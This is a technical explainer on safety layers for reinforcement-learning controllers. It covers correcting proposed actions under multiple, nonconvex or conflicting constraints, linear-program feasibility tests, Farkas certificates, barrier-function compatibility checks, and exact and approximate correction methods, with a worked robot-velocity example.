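# Safety Layers in Reinforcement Learning When Constraints Are Multiple, Nonconvex or Impossible to Satisfy

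## What a safety layer does and when the simple version fails

Reinforcement learning trains a program to control a system by trial and error. At each time step, the program reads the system's state, such as a robot's position and speed or the temperatures in a datacenter, and picks an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. The rule that turns a state into an action is called the policy and is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. In most physical tasks the action is continuous, which means it consists of real numbers, such as two motor forces, rather than a choice from a short list.

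Trial and error is a poor fit for machines that can break or hurt someone. Designers can penalize unsafe behavior in the reward, but the policy then has to act unsafely many times before the penalty has much effect. A safety layer takes each action the policy proposes and changes it as little as possible to satisfy a set of stated limits before the action reaches the system.

A safety layer is one of several ways to keep a policy within limits. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods with hard guarantees and sorts them by how they change the action. Action replacement swaps an unsafe action for some safe one, often from a cautious backup controller. Action masking restricts the policy to safe actions before it chooses. Action projection, which is what a safety layer does, moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. Replacement performed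 best on average in the paper's benchmarks, a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), but projection is attractive because it keeps as much of the policy's choice as the limits allow.

### The correction problem

Write s for the state, p for the proposed action and a for a candidate corrected action. A per-step constraint is a limit that has to hold after every single step, and not merely on average over a run. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, attach a safety signal cᵢ to each limit: a measurable quantity, such as a temperature, that has to stay at or below a bound dᵢ. The correction problem is then

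minimize ½‖a − p‖² subject to cᵢ(s, a) ≤ dᵢ for every i.

Here ‖a − p‖ is the straight-line distance between the two actions, and cᵢ(s, a) is the value of the signal one step after the system takes action a in state s. The safe action set contains the actions that satisfy every constraint in the current state. The correction problem is feasible if this set has at least one member and infeasible if it is empty. The safety layer leaves a proposal unchanged if it is already in the set.

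The trouble is that nobody knows cᵢ(s, a) in advance, and it could be a complicated function of the action. The linearized constraint model replaces it with a straight-line estimate:

cᵢ(s, a) ≈ cᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s) · a.

The first term is the current reading of the signal. The second is the sum of the action's components, each multiplied by its slope from the list gᵢ. Dalal and colleagues use a small neural network to compute the slopes from the state. They train it before the reinforcement learning starts, on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and found that a single layer of ten hidden neurons was enough. Training on episodes that repeated one random action throughout gave lower prediction error than training on episodes with a new random action at each step, but the resulting safety layer protected the system less well.

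If bᵢ = dᵢ − cᵢ(s) stands for the room left before the limit, each constraint reads gᵢ · a ≤ bᵢ. For an action with two components this is everything on one side of a straight line, and in general it is a half-space. Where half-spaces overlap they form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Minimizing a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program (QP), a type of problem for which reliable solvers exist and which here has exactly one solution whenever it is feasible. In geometric terms the solution is the projection of the proposal:

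proj(p) = the point of the safe action set nearest to p.

Many recent layers derive their linear constraints from a control barrier function (CBF) instead of a learned signal. A CBF is a function h of the state that is positive where the system is safe. The constraint limits how fast h may fall, depending on its current value: (rate of change of h) ≥ −αh, where α is a positive constant in the simplest case. If the system's motion depends linearly on the action, the actions that satisfy this constraint also form a half-space. The projection step stays the same, and *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines its "constraint projection layer" as a projection onto a convex set that varies with the state.

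Two more notions are needed to say which constraints shape the answer. A constraint binds if it holds with equality at the corrected action, gᵢ · a = bᵢ, and pushes on it. The strength of the push is the constraint's multiplier λᵢ, a number that is never negative and is zero for a constraint that does not bind. The corrected action is the proposal minus all the pushes:

a = p − (λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + …).

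Only constraints that hold with equality can contribute to the sum. MIT's lecture notes *Nonlinear Optimization* (2025) give this rule under its usual name, complementary slackness. Binding constraints are also called active, though definitions vary slightly. Mishkin, in *computing projections*, counts a constraint as active whenever it holds with equality, while Dalal and colleagues require a positive multiplier, which is the stricter sense of "binding".

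### The closed form of 2018

When Dalal and colleagues wrote, running a QP solver inside a neural network was slow and awkward. They avoided it with one simplifying assumption: at most one constraint binds at a time. If a solution exists and the assumption holds, they state, basic arithmetic gives the answer. For each constraint compute

λᵢ = max(0, (gᵢ · p − bᵢ) / (gᵢ · gᵢ)),

take the constraint k with the largest λ, and return a = p − λₖgₖ. The numerator is the amount by which the proposal overshoots the limit. The correction moves the action at right angles to the limiting line until it just touches it. For a single constraint this is the textbook projection onto a half-space, which Skaf (2005) reproduces in a code example based on Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization*. It takes three lines of code and costs next to nothing, and training can pass gradients through it almost everywhere.

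They justify the assumption on physical grounds. When an agent moves around a space and each obstacle has its own distance constraint, only one obstacle is nearest at any moment. If a small, known number of constraints bind at once, they mention trying the possible combinations. For intersecting constraints, they suggest merging signals, for instance by treating the smaller of two wall distances as one quantity.

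The experiments supported the method in the cases it was designed for. In two tasks the policy steered a ball toward a moving target inside an interval or a cube by setting its velocity, and in two others it steered a spaceship with thrusters through a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. None of the ten training runs per task broke a constraint when the layer was used. Penalties in the reward failed to prevent violations at any of the six settings tested. The paper also reports no difficulty near corners, though the setup probably helped. The layer began correcting the ball at a distance of 0.1 from the walls of a cube with sides of length 1. The walls meet at right angles, so slowing the ball toward one does not speed it up toward another. The closed form could therefore correct for one wall on one step and for the next wall on the following step.

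The rule for picking k can fail even when the assumption holds. Suppose the action has one component, the proposal is 2, and the limits are a ≤ 1 and 2a ≤ 1. Only the second limit, which is equivalent to a ≤ 0.5, binds at the right answer. But the formula gives it a multiplier of 0.75 and gives the first a multiplier of 1, so the rule picks the first limit and returns the unsafe action a = 1. The rule fails because the multiplier depends on the scale of the slopes. Choosing the constraint with the largest λᵢ‖gᵢ‖, which is the distance from the proposal to the limit and doesn't depend on that scale, fixes the rule whenever only one constraint binds.

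Some systems still use a single constraint even though the computational reason for doing so is gone. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2022), a set of driving benchmarks, combines collisions and leaving the road into one cost signal so that the closed form applies. But a single linear constraint has a straight boundary, so where the set of safe actions has a corner, the constraint either admits some unsafe actions or rules out some safe ones. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) places a CBF layer called AEGIS after a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. AEGIS uses a QP solver, but an earlier stage selects the single most critical obstacle in the scene, and the guarantee against collision covers only that obstacle.

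### A small example

Consider a robot on a flat floor whose action is its velocity, with a₁ the speed to the right and a₂ the speed forward. Its motors allow any action in the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. The policy proposes (1, 0.5), and two constraints apply:

C1: a₁ ≤ 0.2

C2: −0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ ≤ −0.1

C1 comes from a wall close on the right, and C2 from a slanted wall ahead and to the left. The left-hand side of C2 is the robot's speed toward the slanted wall. Its negative limit means the robot is already too close and has to back away at a speed of at least 0.1, so standing still is not safe either.

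The proposal breaks C1 by 0.8. It meets C2 (−0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2) because moving quickly to the right also takes the robot away from the slanted wall. The closed form therefore corrects only for C1, with slopes (1, 0) and multiplier 0.8, and returns (0.2, 0.5). This correction removes most of the rightward motion that kept C2 satisfied, so the robot now moves toward the slanted wall at −0.12 + 0.40 = 0.28, which breaks C2 by 0.38.

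Both constraints bind at the nearest safe action, (0.2, 0.025), where their boundaries cross. If only C1 bound, the answer would be (0.2, 0.5), which is unsafe. C2 cannot bind alone, because the proposal already satisfies it and would need no correction. The proposal violates only one constraint, so counting violated constraints is not enough to determine how many will bind.

Goel (2026), in *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections*, gives a condition under which correcting a single broken constraint is enough. For each constraint that the proposal meets, one multiplies its slopes by the matching slopes of the broken constraint and adds up the products. If no total is negative, the correction cannot make any of those constraints worse, and the closed form is exact. In the example the total is −0.6. Moving the action 0.8 to the left raises the left-hand side of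 C2 by 0.48, but C2 had only 0.1 to spare, so the corrected action breaks it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With 0.5 to spare, the closed form would have been right despite the negative total. Checking the corrected action directly also takes little computation. The filter in *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026), designed for robots that can move in any direction, projects onto the broken constraint and then checks the other one before accepting the action.

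### Where the assumptions break

The 2018 method requires that at most one constraint is binding and at least one action is safe. Its linear model also requires the safe actions to form a single convex region. Each of these conditions can fail in ordinary situations.

Several constraints can bind at once when a robot drives into the corner of a room or when robots have to avoid each other. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces* (Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to three agents on a plane. It drops the assumption that only one constraint binds at a time, because if A has to keep clear of B, then B has to keep clear of A, and the constraints come in pairs. A single machine can have the same problem. The quadrotor layer in *CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) has four limits on tilt and one condition that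 makes tilt error and spin decay. It adjusts three torques, so up to three of the five constraints can bind together.

When an obstacle is straight ahead, a robot can pass it on the left or the right, but the average of those two moves leads into the obstacle, so the safe moves do not form a convex set. A linear constraint on velocity at one instant can hide this split, because it only limits how fast the robot approaches. The split then shows up over several steps. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that repeated corrections can hold a robot safely at the edge of an obstacle without ever giving it a way round. Its method generates a left and a right route, scores both, and pulls the correction toward the better one. The share of runs that finished the task without a collision was 49.7%, compared with 47.2% for AEGIS.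 The gain is small, with only ten runs per task, and the share fell in one of the four groups of tasks, so the paper's account of the problem is more convincing than its evidence that the method helps.

No safe action exists when a car is going too fast to stop in time and has no room to swerve. At 54 km/h, for example, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 14 meters to stop. If someone steps into the road 10 meters ahead, no braking command satisfies the constraint. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts objects into the path of driving models, checked how often braking at up to 8 m/s² could not prevent a collision. With a look-ahead time of half a second, braking was not enough in 22% of the samples in one of its two datasets and 28% in the other. The check did not consider swerving, which might have prevented some of these collisions.

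Sheebaelhamd and colleagues point out that earlier corrections can lead a system into such a state, even if each was valid when made, because motors and brakes have limited strength. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, likewise trace infeasible QPs to conflicts between safety constraints and actuator limits. The hard guarantees that Krasowski and colleagues survey require the projection to be feasible at every step. When it isn't, a sound QP solver reports that it has found no solution, but the closed form still returns an action.

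## Testing whether all the constraints can be met

Before choosing how to correct an action, it makes sense to test whether any action satisfies all the constraints. The test takes little computation, and most of the work is in writing down the right constraints.

### Listing the constraints

*Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety layer with many constraints, which controls the direction a small inspection satellite faces. The layer has to keep the antenna in contact with a ground station at scheduled times, avoid certain directions, limit the time spent in orientations that are bad for the satellite's temperature, and let the solar panels collect enough power. It also limits how fast the satellite turns, rules out maneuvers that could damage the structure, and "when possible"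 spares the reaction wheels, which spin to turn the satellite.

The constraint that protects the wheels is a preference, but the one that prevents structural damage must hold because such damage is permanent. Designers should mark which constraints may never be broken before they run the test, because that ranking determines which ones are relaxed in a conflict (a later section covers how). Actuator limits also belong on the list and are always unbreakable, since a motor at full power cannot deliver more.

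Some constraints don't contain the action. The wheels change the satellite's rate of rotation immediately but its direction only afterwards, so a constraint on direction has slopes of zero and reduces to 0 ≤ bᵢ, which either every action satisfies or none does. McQuinn and colleagues differentiate such constraints until the action appears, and use the result instead.

The list must also separate constraints that must all hold from constraints of which at least one must hold. Suppose an obstacle fills the square between 1 and 2 meters in both x and y. The robot is outside it if x ≤ 1 or x ≥ 2 or y ≤ 1 or y ≥ 2. If the list treats all four as compulsory, the robot has to be on both sides of the obstacle at once, and the test will wrongly report a conflict. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes a milder version of this mistake.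 If the safe region is the union of two sets, a QP that enforces the barrier conditions of both can rule out safe actions even when the QP is feasible.

Constraints that offer alternatives, such as the four sides of a square obstacle, should be tested with one alternative chosen for each obstacle. The constraints conflict only if every combination of choices fails. One square obstacle requires four runs, but five require 4⁵ = 1,024, so nonconvex safe sets need their own methods.

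### The feasibility test

For constraints that must all hold, the test is a linear program, an optimization problem in which both the cost and the constraints are linear. It loosens every constraint by the same amount t and looks for the smallest t that works:

minimize t subject to gᵢ · a ≤ bᵢ + t for every i.

The actuator limits stay in the program without the t, because the motors can't exceed them. If the smallest t is zero or negative, at least one action satisfies all the constraints, and −t is the margin. If the smallest t is positive, the constraints conflict, and its size measures how far they are from being compatible, which a QP solver's failure report doesn't show. The program has only one more variable than the action has components, so a layer can solve it at every time step.

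In the running example, C1 (a₁ ≤ 0.2) and C2 (−0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ ≤ −0.1) are easy to satisfy together. The smallest t is −0.51, which the robot achieves by reversing at full speed. Now suppose a cart is following close behind, so that the robot has to keep moving forward:

C3: a₂ ≥ 0.2

The smallest t rises to about 0.058, so no action satisfies all three constraints. The best compromise, (0.258, 0.142), violates each of them by that amount. Because the proposal already meets C3, the closed form returns the same unsafe action as before, with no indication that the constraints can't all be met.

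The size of t depends on the constraints' units. If one constraint is in degrees and another in meters, loosening both by 0.1 means little. Dividing each constraint by the length of its slopes gᵢ fixes this, since t then measures distance between actions. In the example, all slopes already have length 1. This scaling doesn't change the sign of t.

*Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2022) uses the same program for barrier functions but maximizes the margin, so its t has the opposite sign.

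### Finding the constraints in conflict

Knowing that there is a conflict is more useful if one also knows which constraints cause it. Farkas' lemma, as *Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026) puts it, leaves two possibilities for a system of linear inequalities: either it has a solution, or a list of nonnegative weights certifies that it has none. For constraints gᵢ · a ≤ bᵢ, the certificate consists of weights yᵢ ≥ 0 such that

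y₁g₁ + y₂g₂ + … = 0 and y₁b₁ + y₂b₂ + … < 0.

Such weights rule out a solution because any action that satisfied all the constraints would also satisfy their weighted sum. The action cancels in that sum, leaving the false statement that zero is at most some negative number. The less obvious half of the lemma is that such weights exist whenever linear constraints conflict.

In the example the weights are 0.6 for C1, 1 for C2 and 0.8 for C3, which in the standard form reads −a₂ ≤ −0.2:

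0.6a₁ + (−0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂) − 0.8a₂ ≤ 0.12 − 0.1 − 0.16, or 0 ≤ −0.14.

These weights are proportional to the multipliers of the linear program, which most solvers return along with t. Dividing the gap of 0.14 by the sum of the weights, 2.4, gives back t = 0.058. Dividing the gap by a single constraint's weight gives how far that constraint would have to move if the others stayed fixed: 0.23 for C1, 0.14 for C2 and 0.175 for C3.

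The motor limits have a weight of zero here, so stronger motors wouldn't help the robot. In an example from Tan and Dimarogonas, wider action limits do help. A system with two action components has to stay in the ring between two ellipses. When each component may range from −3 to 3, a safe action exists everywhere in the ring, but when the range shrinks to between −2 and 2, no safe action exists at the state (−1.5, −1.25). By their formulas, the barrier function for the outer ellipse requires 1.75a₁ + 1.05a₂ ≥ 5.96 at that state, and with both components at 2 the left-hand side only reaches 5.6. The certificate puts weight on that constraint and on the limits of the two action components, and zero weight on the other barrier function's constraint. With a limit of 3, the left-hand side can reach 8.4, so a safe action exists.

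Both conflicts involve three constraints, which is the most ever needed to show a conflict when the action is two-dimensional. Helly's theorem states that if a finite collection of convex sets in m dimensions has no point in common, then some m + 1 or fewer of them already have no point in common. For linear constraints, the certificate shows the same limit. Its weights must satisfy m equations for the slopes to cancel, plus one that fixes their overall scale, and a linear program with m + 1 equations always has an optimal solution with at most m + 1 nonzero entries. The simplex method returns such a solution, while other solvers may spread the weight over more constraints.

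The theorem also shows why checking constraints in pairs is not enough. The action (0.2, 0.025) satisfies C1 and C2, (0.2, 0.2) satisfies C1 and C3, and (0.5, 0.2) satisfies C2 and C3, but no action satisfies all three. Checking pairs is enough only if the action has a single component. With 20 constraints on a two-dimensional action there are 1,140 triples, but the linear program finds a conflicting one without checking each triple in turn.

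A certificate identifies one conflicting group of constraints, but there may be others, so the test has to run again after any repair. The theorem also requires each constraint to define a convex set, so it does not apply to a list that contains either-or constraints.

### Conflicts that exist only in the model

A positive t proves that the constraints as written cannot all be met, but a safe action may still exist, because the constraints are usually a simplified and cautious description of the system.

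Linearization can cause false conflicts. The power of an electric heater grows with the square of its current, so a linear model fitted at 20% of full current predicts that full current will give only 36% of full power. If a room needs 50% to stay above its minimum temperature, the test reports a conflict even though turning up the heater would keep the room warm enough. Linearization can also hide real conflicts. The sideways grip of a tire levels off as the wheels turn further, so a linear model fitted to gentle steering can predict that a swerve will be safe when the car cannot perform it.

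Safety margins can also create conflicts between constraints. Suppose C3 required a forward speed of only 0.02. The three constraints would then be compatible, but with less than 0.002 to spare, so adding a margin of 0.01 to each would make them conflict. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026), which deals with systems that respond late to their controls, proves that this problem arises only with multiple constraints. In its setting, a single barrier function that works without a margin also works with one, but a compatible pair can become incompatible when margins are added to both.

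Verification methods can have the same effect. Krasowski and colleagues describe the usual approach, which is to compute the reachable set, meaning all the states the system could get to after an action, and accept the action only if the whole set is safe. Exact reachable sets are hard to compute, so methods use a larger set that certainly contains the true one. The check therefore never accepts an unsafe action, but it rejects some safe ones, and when few actions are safe it may reject them all.

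One can tell the two kinds of conflict apart by repeating the test without the margins, trying candidate actions in the full nonlinear model, or computing a tighter estimate of the reachable set. If t is no larger than the margin built into each of the loosened constraints, the margins alone explain the conflict. The margins are still needed, because an action found without them is safe only while the disturbance they guard against stays small. For the car that is going too fast to stop, no braking command will work, however accurate the model.

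### Several barrier functions under input limits

Barrier functions are compatible at a state if a single action satisfies all their constraints there. Functions that each work on their own may still be incompatible. The linear program checks compatibility at one state, but a designer would like to know in advance that it holds at every state the system may visit. Recent methods for checking this range from a formula to hours of computation, and the faster ones cover fewer systems.

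*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) identifies a class of systems in which constraints cannot conflict. In these systems, each of several quantities, such as positions, has a lower and an upper bound. There are as many quantities as action components, and the actions can influence each quantity independently of the others. The proof uses a form of Farkas' lemma. The two constraints on one quantity have opposite slopes, and slopes that belong to different quantities cannot cancel each other, so the weights can cancel the action only if they are equal within each pair. The weighted sum of the limits is then a positive multiple of the distance between the bounds, so it is never negative and no certificate of conflict exists. The only check needed is whether the system belongs to the class. However, the paper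 states that the result doesn't yet account for bounds on the actions.

With input bounds, the constant α in the barrier constraints matters. Spiller, Isbono and Schitz (2025), in *Feasibility of multiple robust control barrier functions for bounding box constraints*, study a system with one action component that controls acceleration and has to keep a position between two bounds despite disturbances. They prove that a feasible action always exists if the system starts in the right set and

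α ≥ 2w √(2 / (d·r)),

where w is the largest disturbance, d the distance between the bounds and r the acceleration the actuator can still guarantee in the worst case. Their example is an aircraft that has to stay inside a climbing corridor 20 meters high. The disturbance can reach 5 m/s², which leaves a guaranteed acceleration of only 0.13 m/s², and the formula requires α to be at least 8.67. With α = 2, some states have no feasible action. These conflicts are of the apparent kind, because the same thrust would be enough with a larger α. The formula applies only to this type of system, with bounds that move together.

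A more general approach checks a few states and extends the result to all the states between them, but this doesn't always work. Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2026), in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls*, give an example with two constraints in which the state lies between 0 and 3 and the action between 0 and 10. Both end states have a feasible action, but at state 1.5 one constraint requires the action to be at least 1.5 and the other at most 1.36. The paper gives conditions under which the extension is valid. Its simplest general test uses one linear program to search for a single action that satisfies the constraints at every corner state. If the constraints curve the right way as the state changes, that action also works everywhere in between. In a model of three heated rooms that have to stay between 25 and 30 °C, setting all heater valves to 78% satisfies all six constraints throughout the range.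 For linear systems with linear safety limits, it is usually enough that each corner has some feasible action, since averages of these actions work for the states in between. The computation happens once, before the system runs. If all the tests fail, it remains unknown whether the constraints can be met throughout the range.

Tan and Dimarogonas get a definite answer for a wider range of systems, but their method takes more computation. Their algorithm covers the safe region with small cubes and solves the linear program at the center of each. A negative margin proves a conflict, while a positive one proves that the constraints are compatible within a distance that depends on how quickly they can change with the state. If that distance doesn't cover the whole cube, the algorithm divides the rest into smaller cubes. For the ring between two ellipses, it took 169 seconds on a laptop to confirm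 compatibility at the looser motor limit and 23 seconds to find the conflict at the tighter one. That system has only two state variables, and the number of cubes grows exponentially with the number of variables. The algorithm may also never finish if the constraints are compatible but the margin falls to zero, unless the user sets a minimum cube size and accepts a weaker answer.

Sum-of-squares methods avoid the grid. By Farkas' lemma, a safe action exists at every state if and only if no state has a certificate of conflict. If all the functions are polynomials, one can try to prove that no such certificate exists by writing a suitable polynomial as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. *Verification and Synthesis of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applies this method to a barrier function combined with a Lyapunov function, which makes the system approach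 a target. It also covers input limits and tests the method on a toy system and a quadrotor. *Safe Control of Semi-Explicit Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026) extends the approach to systems whose states must also satisfy algebraic equations. It weakens the requirements by imposing the barrier condition only on the boundary of the safe set, while the input limits apply everywhere. Limits on the overall length of the action, such as a cap on total thrust in any direction, need a different version of the lemma, which *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) supplies.

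These methods rely on polynomials, and according to the 2024 paper, a safe region with a complicated shape would need one of very high degree, which makes the problem large and numerically unreliable. The sum-of-squares test in *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) is also sufficient but not necessary, so the constraints may still be compatible if it finds no proof that they are.

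## Correcting an action when several constraints bind

Once the feasibility test shows that some action satisfies every constraint, the layer must find the nearest such action. For linear constraints, this takes only a short calculation once the binding constraints are known, so most of the work is in identifying them.

### The joint correction

An action solves the correction problem if it satisfies every constraint and equals the proposed action minus the sum of the gradients of the constraints that hold with equality, each scaled by a nonnegative multiplier. These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions.

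Suppose someone guesses the set of binding constraints. Each of them then holds with equality, gᵢ · a = bᵢ, and substituting the proposal minus the pushes for a gives one linear equation per constraint in the guess:

Σⱼ (gᵢ · gⱼ) λⱼ = gᵢ · p − bᵢ.

The sum runs over the guessed constraints. The right-hand side is the amount by which the proposal overshoots constraint i, and is negative if the proposal has room to spare. The left-hand side is the combined effect of every push on constraint i, including the pushes made for other constraints, which the single-constraint formula leaves out.

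In the running example, the slopes of C1 and C2 each have length 1, and their product is −0.6. The proposal (1, 0.5) overshoots C1 by 0.8 and has 0.1 to spare on C2, so the equations are

λ₁ − 0.6λ₂ = 0.8

−0.6λ₁ + λ₂ = −0.1.

The solution is λ₁ = 1.156 and λ₂ = 0.594, and the corrected action is

(1, 0.5) − 1.156 × (1, 0) − 0.594 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, 0.025).

Both multipliers are positive and the action is also within the motor limits, so the guess was right. The push from C1 is larger than the 0.8 in the single-constraint formula because it must also cancel the 0.356 of rightward motion that the push from C2 adds.

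The other guesses each fail a check:

| Guessed binding set | Multipliers | Resulting action | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | (1, 0.5) | Breaks C1 |
| C1 | 0.8 | (0.2, 0.5) | Breaks C2 |
| C2 | −0.1 | (0.94, 0.58) | Negative multiplier, and breaks C1 |
| C1 and C2 | 1.156 and 0.594 | (0.2, 0.025) | Passes |

These multipliers are for the objective ½‖a − p‖² and would double if the objective were the full squared distance. Each multiplier is the rate at which the objective falls as its limit is loosened. Moving C1's limit from 0.2 to 0.21 lowers the objective by about 0.0115, close to 0.01 × λ₁, and the same change to C2's limit would lower it by about half as much.

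*On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) had already given an explicit solution, case by case, for two constraints: one barrier constraint and one that steers the system toward a target. In *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) prove a version for any number of constraints. Their proof assumes that the slopes of the binding constraints, those that hold with equality, are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Under this assumption, an action with m components has at most m binding constraints.

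That assumption matters when implementing the test, which requires every constraint outside the guess to hold with strict inequality. If a list contains the same constraint twice and it binds, the test rejects every guess, because either a copy outside the guess holds only with equality, or the guess includes both copies and the equations have no unique solution. Allowing constraints outside the guess to hold with equality avoids the problem.

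### Correcting one constraint after another

Applying the single-constraint formula to each constraint in turn can produce an action that violates a constraint corrected earlier. In the example, correcting for C1 gives (0.2, 0.5), and then correcting for C2 gives (0.428, 0.196), which violates C1 again by 0.228.

Repeating the two corrections works here, but slowly. Each round multiplies the violation by the square of the product of the slopes, which is 0.36. After the seventh correction for C1, the action breaks C2 by less than 0.001. If the product were −0.99, the two corrections would move the action in almost opposite directions. Each round would then leave 98% of the violation, and reducing it a thousandfold would take 344 rounds.

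Repeated corrections can also end at a safe action that is not the nearest one to the proposal. For example, with the limits a₁ ≤ 0 and 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ ≤ 0 and the proposal (0.6, 0.8), the nearest safe action is (0, 0), at a distance of 1. Correcting for the first limit and then the second gives (−0.384, 0.288), which is safe but 1.11 from the proposal. Dykstra's algorithm fixes this by adding back each constraint's previous correction before projecting onto that constraint again, though it may still need many rounds.

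If the constraints conflict, the corrections never settle on one action. With C3 (a₂ ≥ 0.2) added to the example, the action soon cycles through (0.284, 0.088), (0.284, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2), each of which breaks at least one constraint. A program that stops after a fixed number of rounds returns one of these actions without warning that it breaks a constraint.

### Solvers and enumeration

Four methods can replace the naive sequence:

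| Method | Exactness | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| General QP solver | Exact to a chosen tolerance | Several linear systems per correction | Runs out of time or iterations |
| Enumeration of binding sets | Exact | One small system per set | Too many sets |
| Repeated approximate projection | Approximate | A fixed number of simple steps | Stops while a constraint is still broken, or short of the nearest action |
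| Merging into a smooth minimum | Exact only for the merged constraint | One closed formula | Rules out safe actions, and breaks down where slopes cancel |

Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, put a QP solver at the end of a policy network for a six-joint industrial robot arm. The QP had 36 constraints on joint position, velocity and torque, and 20 more to prevent collisions. Their interior-point method, which solves a series of linear systems, usually converged in about five iterations. They fixed the number at ten so that a graphics processor could solve many problems in parallel.

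The layer added 4 milliseconds to a 60-millisecond training step. In simulation, the arm never collided during 7,000 training episodes under any of three ways of updating the policy. Without the layer, it did not learn to avoid collisions. A real arm then learned a simpler reaching task for six hours next to a cake and never touched it. But the paper doesn't discuss infeasible problems. The solver returns an output after ten iterations whether or not it has converged, so such a layer should check the output against the constraints before using it.

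The computation required by an interior-point method typically grows with the cube of the number of action components, according to *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints* (2024). The amount is small for a robot with a few motors, but reinforcement learning often runs thousands of simulations at once, and each needs its own correction at every step. Certification can be a bigger obstacle than speed. Mestres and colleagues point out that a solver inside a flight control loop would have to be certified for every flight scenario.

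Some newer layers that look several steps ahead also use QP solvers. *A Differentiable Chassis Safety Layer for Intelligent Vehicle Motion Control* (2026) corrects a planned sequence of ten steering commands by solving one QP per command, using the state predicted after each correction to set up the next QP. Each QP minimizes only its own correction, so the total change to the sequence may be larger than necessary.

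Enumeration tries every possible binding set, as in the table of guesses above, so it needs no general solver. It also tests feasibility. C1, C2 and C3 form seven sets of at most two constraints, and all seven fail. This proves that no action satisfies all three constraints, because if they were compatible, some linearly independent set would pass, provided the last check allows equality.

The number of sets grows quickly. Pham and colleagues' 56 constraints on six joints would give about 37 million, although many can be excluded because a joint can't be at its upper and lower limits at the same time. Mestres and colleagues timed enumeration against OSQP, a widely used QP solver, on 500 random problems for each combination of sizes. Enumeration was faster when the action had many components and there were few constraints, and OSQP was faster in the opposite case.

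Their algorithm also avoids most of the search. The binding set usually stays the same from one time step to the next, so the algorithm tests the previous set first. If that set passes, the action is exact, and if it fails, the algorithm searches again. In a simulation of an aircraft with limits on its roll and yaw rates, the search ran at 8 of 3,000 time steps. This reduces the average computation time, but a controller with a hard deadline still has to leave enough time for the full search.

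For systems whose constraints cannot conflict, Cohen and colleagues avoid the search by changing what "nearest" means. They weight the distance so that correcting for one constraint no longer affects the others, which gives each multiplier its own formula. In the running example, they would measure distance by how much a correction changes the speed toward each wall. The layer reduces the speed toward the right wall from 1 to 0.2 and leaves the speed toward the slanted wall at −0.2. The resulting action, (0.2, −0.1), is safe, but its ordinary distance from the proposal is 1.0, compared with 0.93 for (0.2, 0.025). The method needs slopes that can vary independently, so it couldn't also handle C3.

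### Repeated approximate projection

Approximate methods that stop early differ in which condition they give up, and some allow small constraint violations. *SAGE* (2026), a method for robots that work next to people, adds a penalty of κ/2 times the squared violation of each constraint to the correction cost and takes a fixed number of Newton steps, each of which solves a local quadratic approximation. Even with unlimited steps, a finite κ leaves some violation. With κ = 99, the penalized answer in the running example breaks C1 by 0.011 and C2 by 0.006, roughly each multiplier divided by κ. *SAGE* uses this approximation only in training, where it provides smoother gradients, and an exact QP still corrects the action that the robot executes.

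The other option is to keep the action safe and accept some distance from the exact projection. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) deals with ellipsoidal safe sets, which arise from quadratic constraints. Its layer starts from a point known to be safe and moves toward the exact projection through a chain of blocks. If the parameters are chosen by the paper's rule, every block's output is safe, and a formula bounds its distance from the exact projection. Stopping early therefore keeps the action safe, though the policy loses some performance. This is the better compromise for actions that reach a real machine, but it requires a safe starting point and an ellipsoidal safe set.

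### Merging constraints into one

If the constraints come from barrier functions h₁ to h_N, one can merge the functions first and then apply the single-constraint formula. The minimum of the functions is positive exactly when all of them are, but it has kinks where one function takes over from another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation*, use a smooth version instead:

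h = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κh₁) + … + e^(−κh_N)).

The positive constant κ sets how closely h follows the smallest hᵢ. The sum in the logarithm is at least as large as its largest term and at most N times that term, so h never exceeds the smallest hᵢ and lies below it by at most ln(N)/κ. If h is at least zero, so is every hᵢ. The gradient of h is a weighted average of the gradients of the hᵢ, with weights wᵢ = e^(−κ(hᵢ − h)) that add up to 1.

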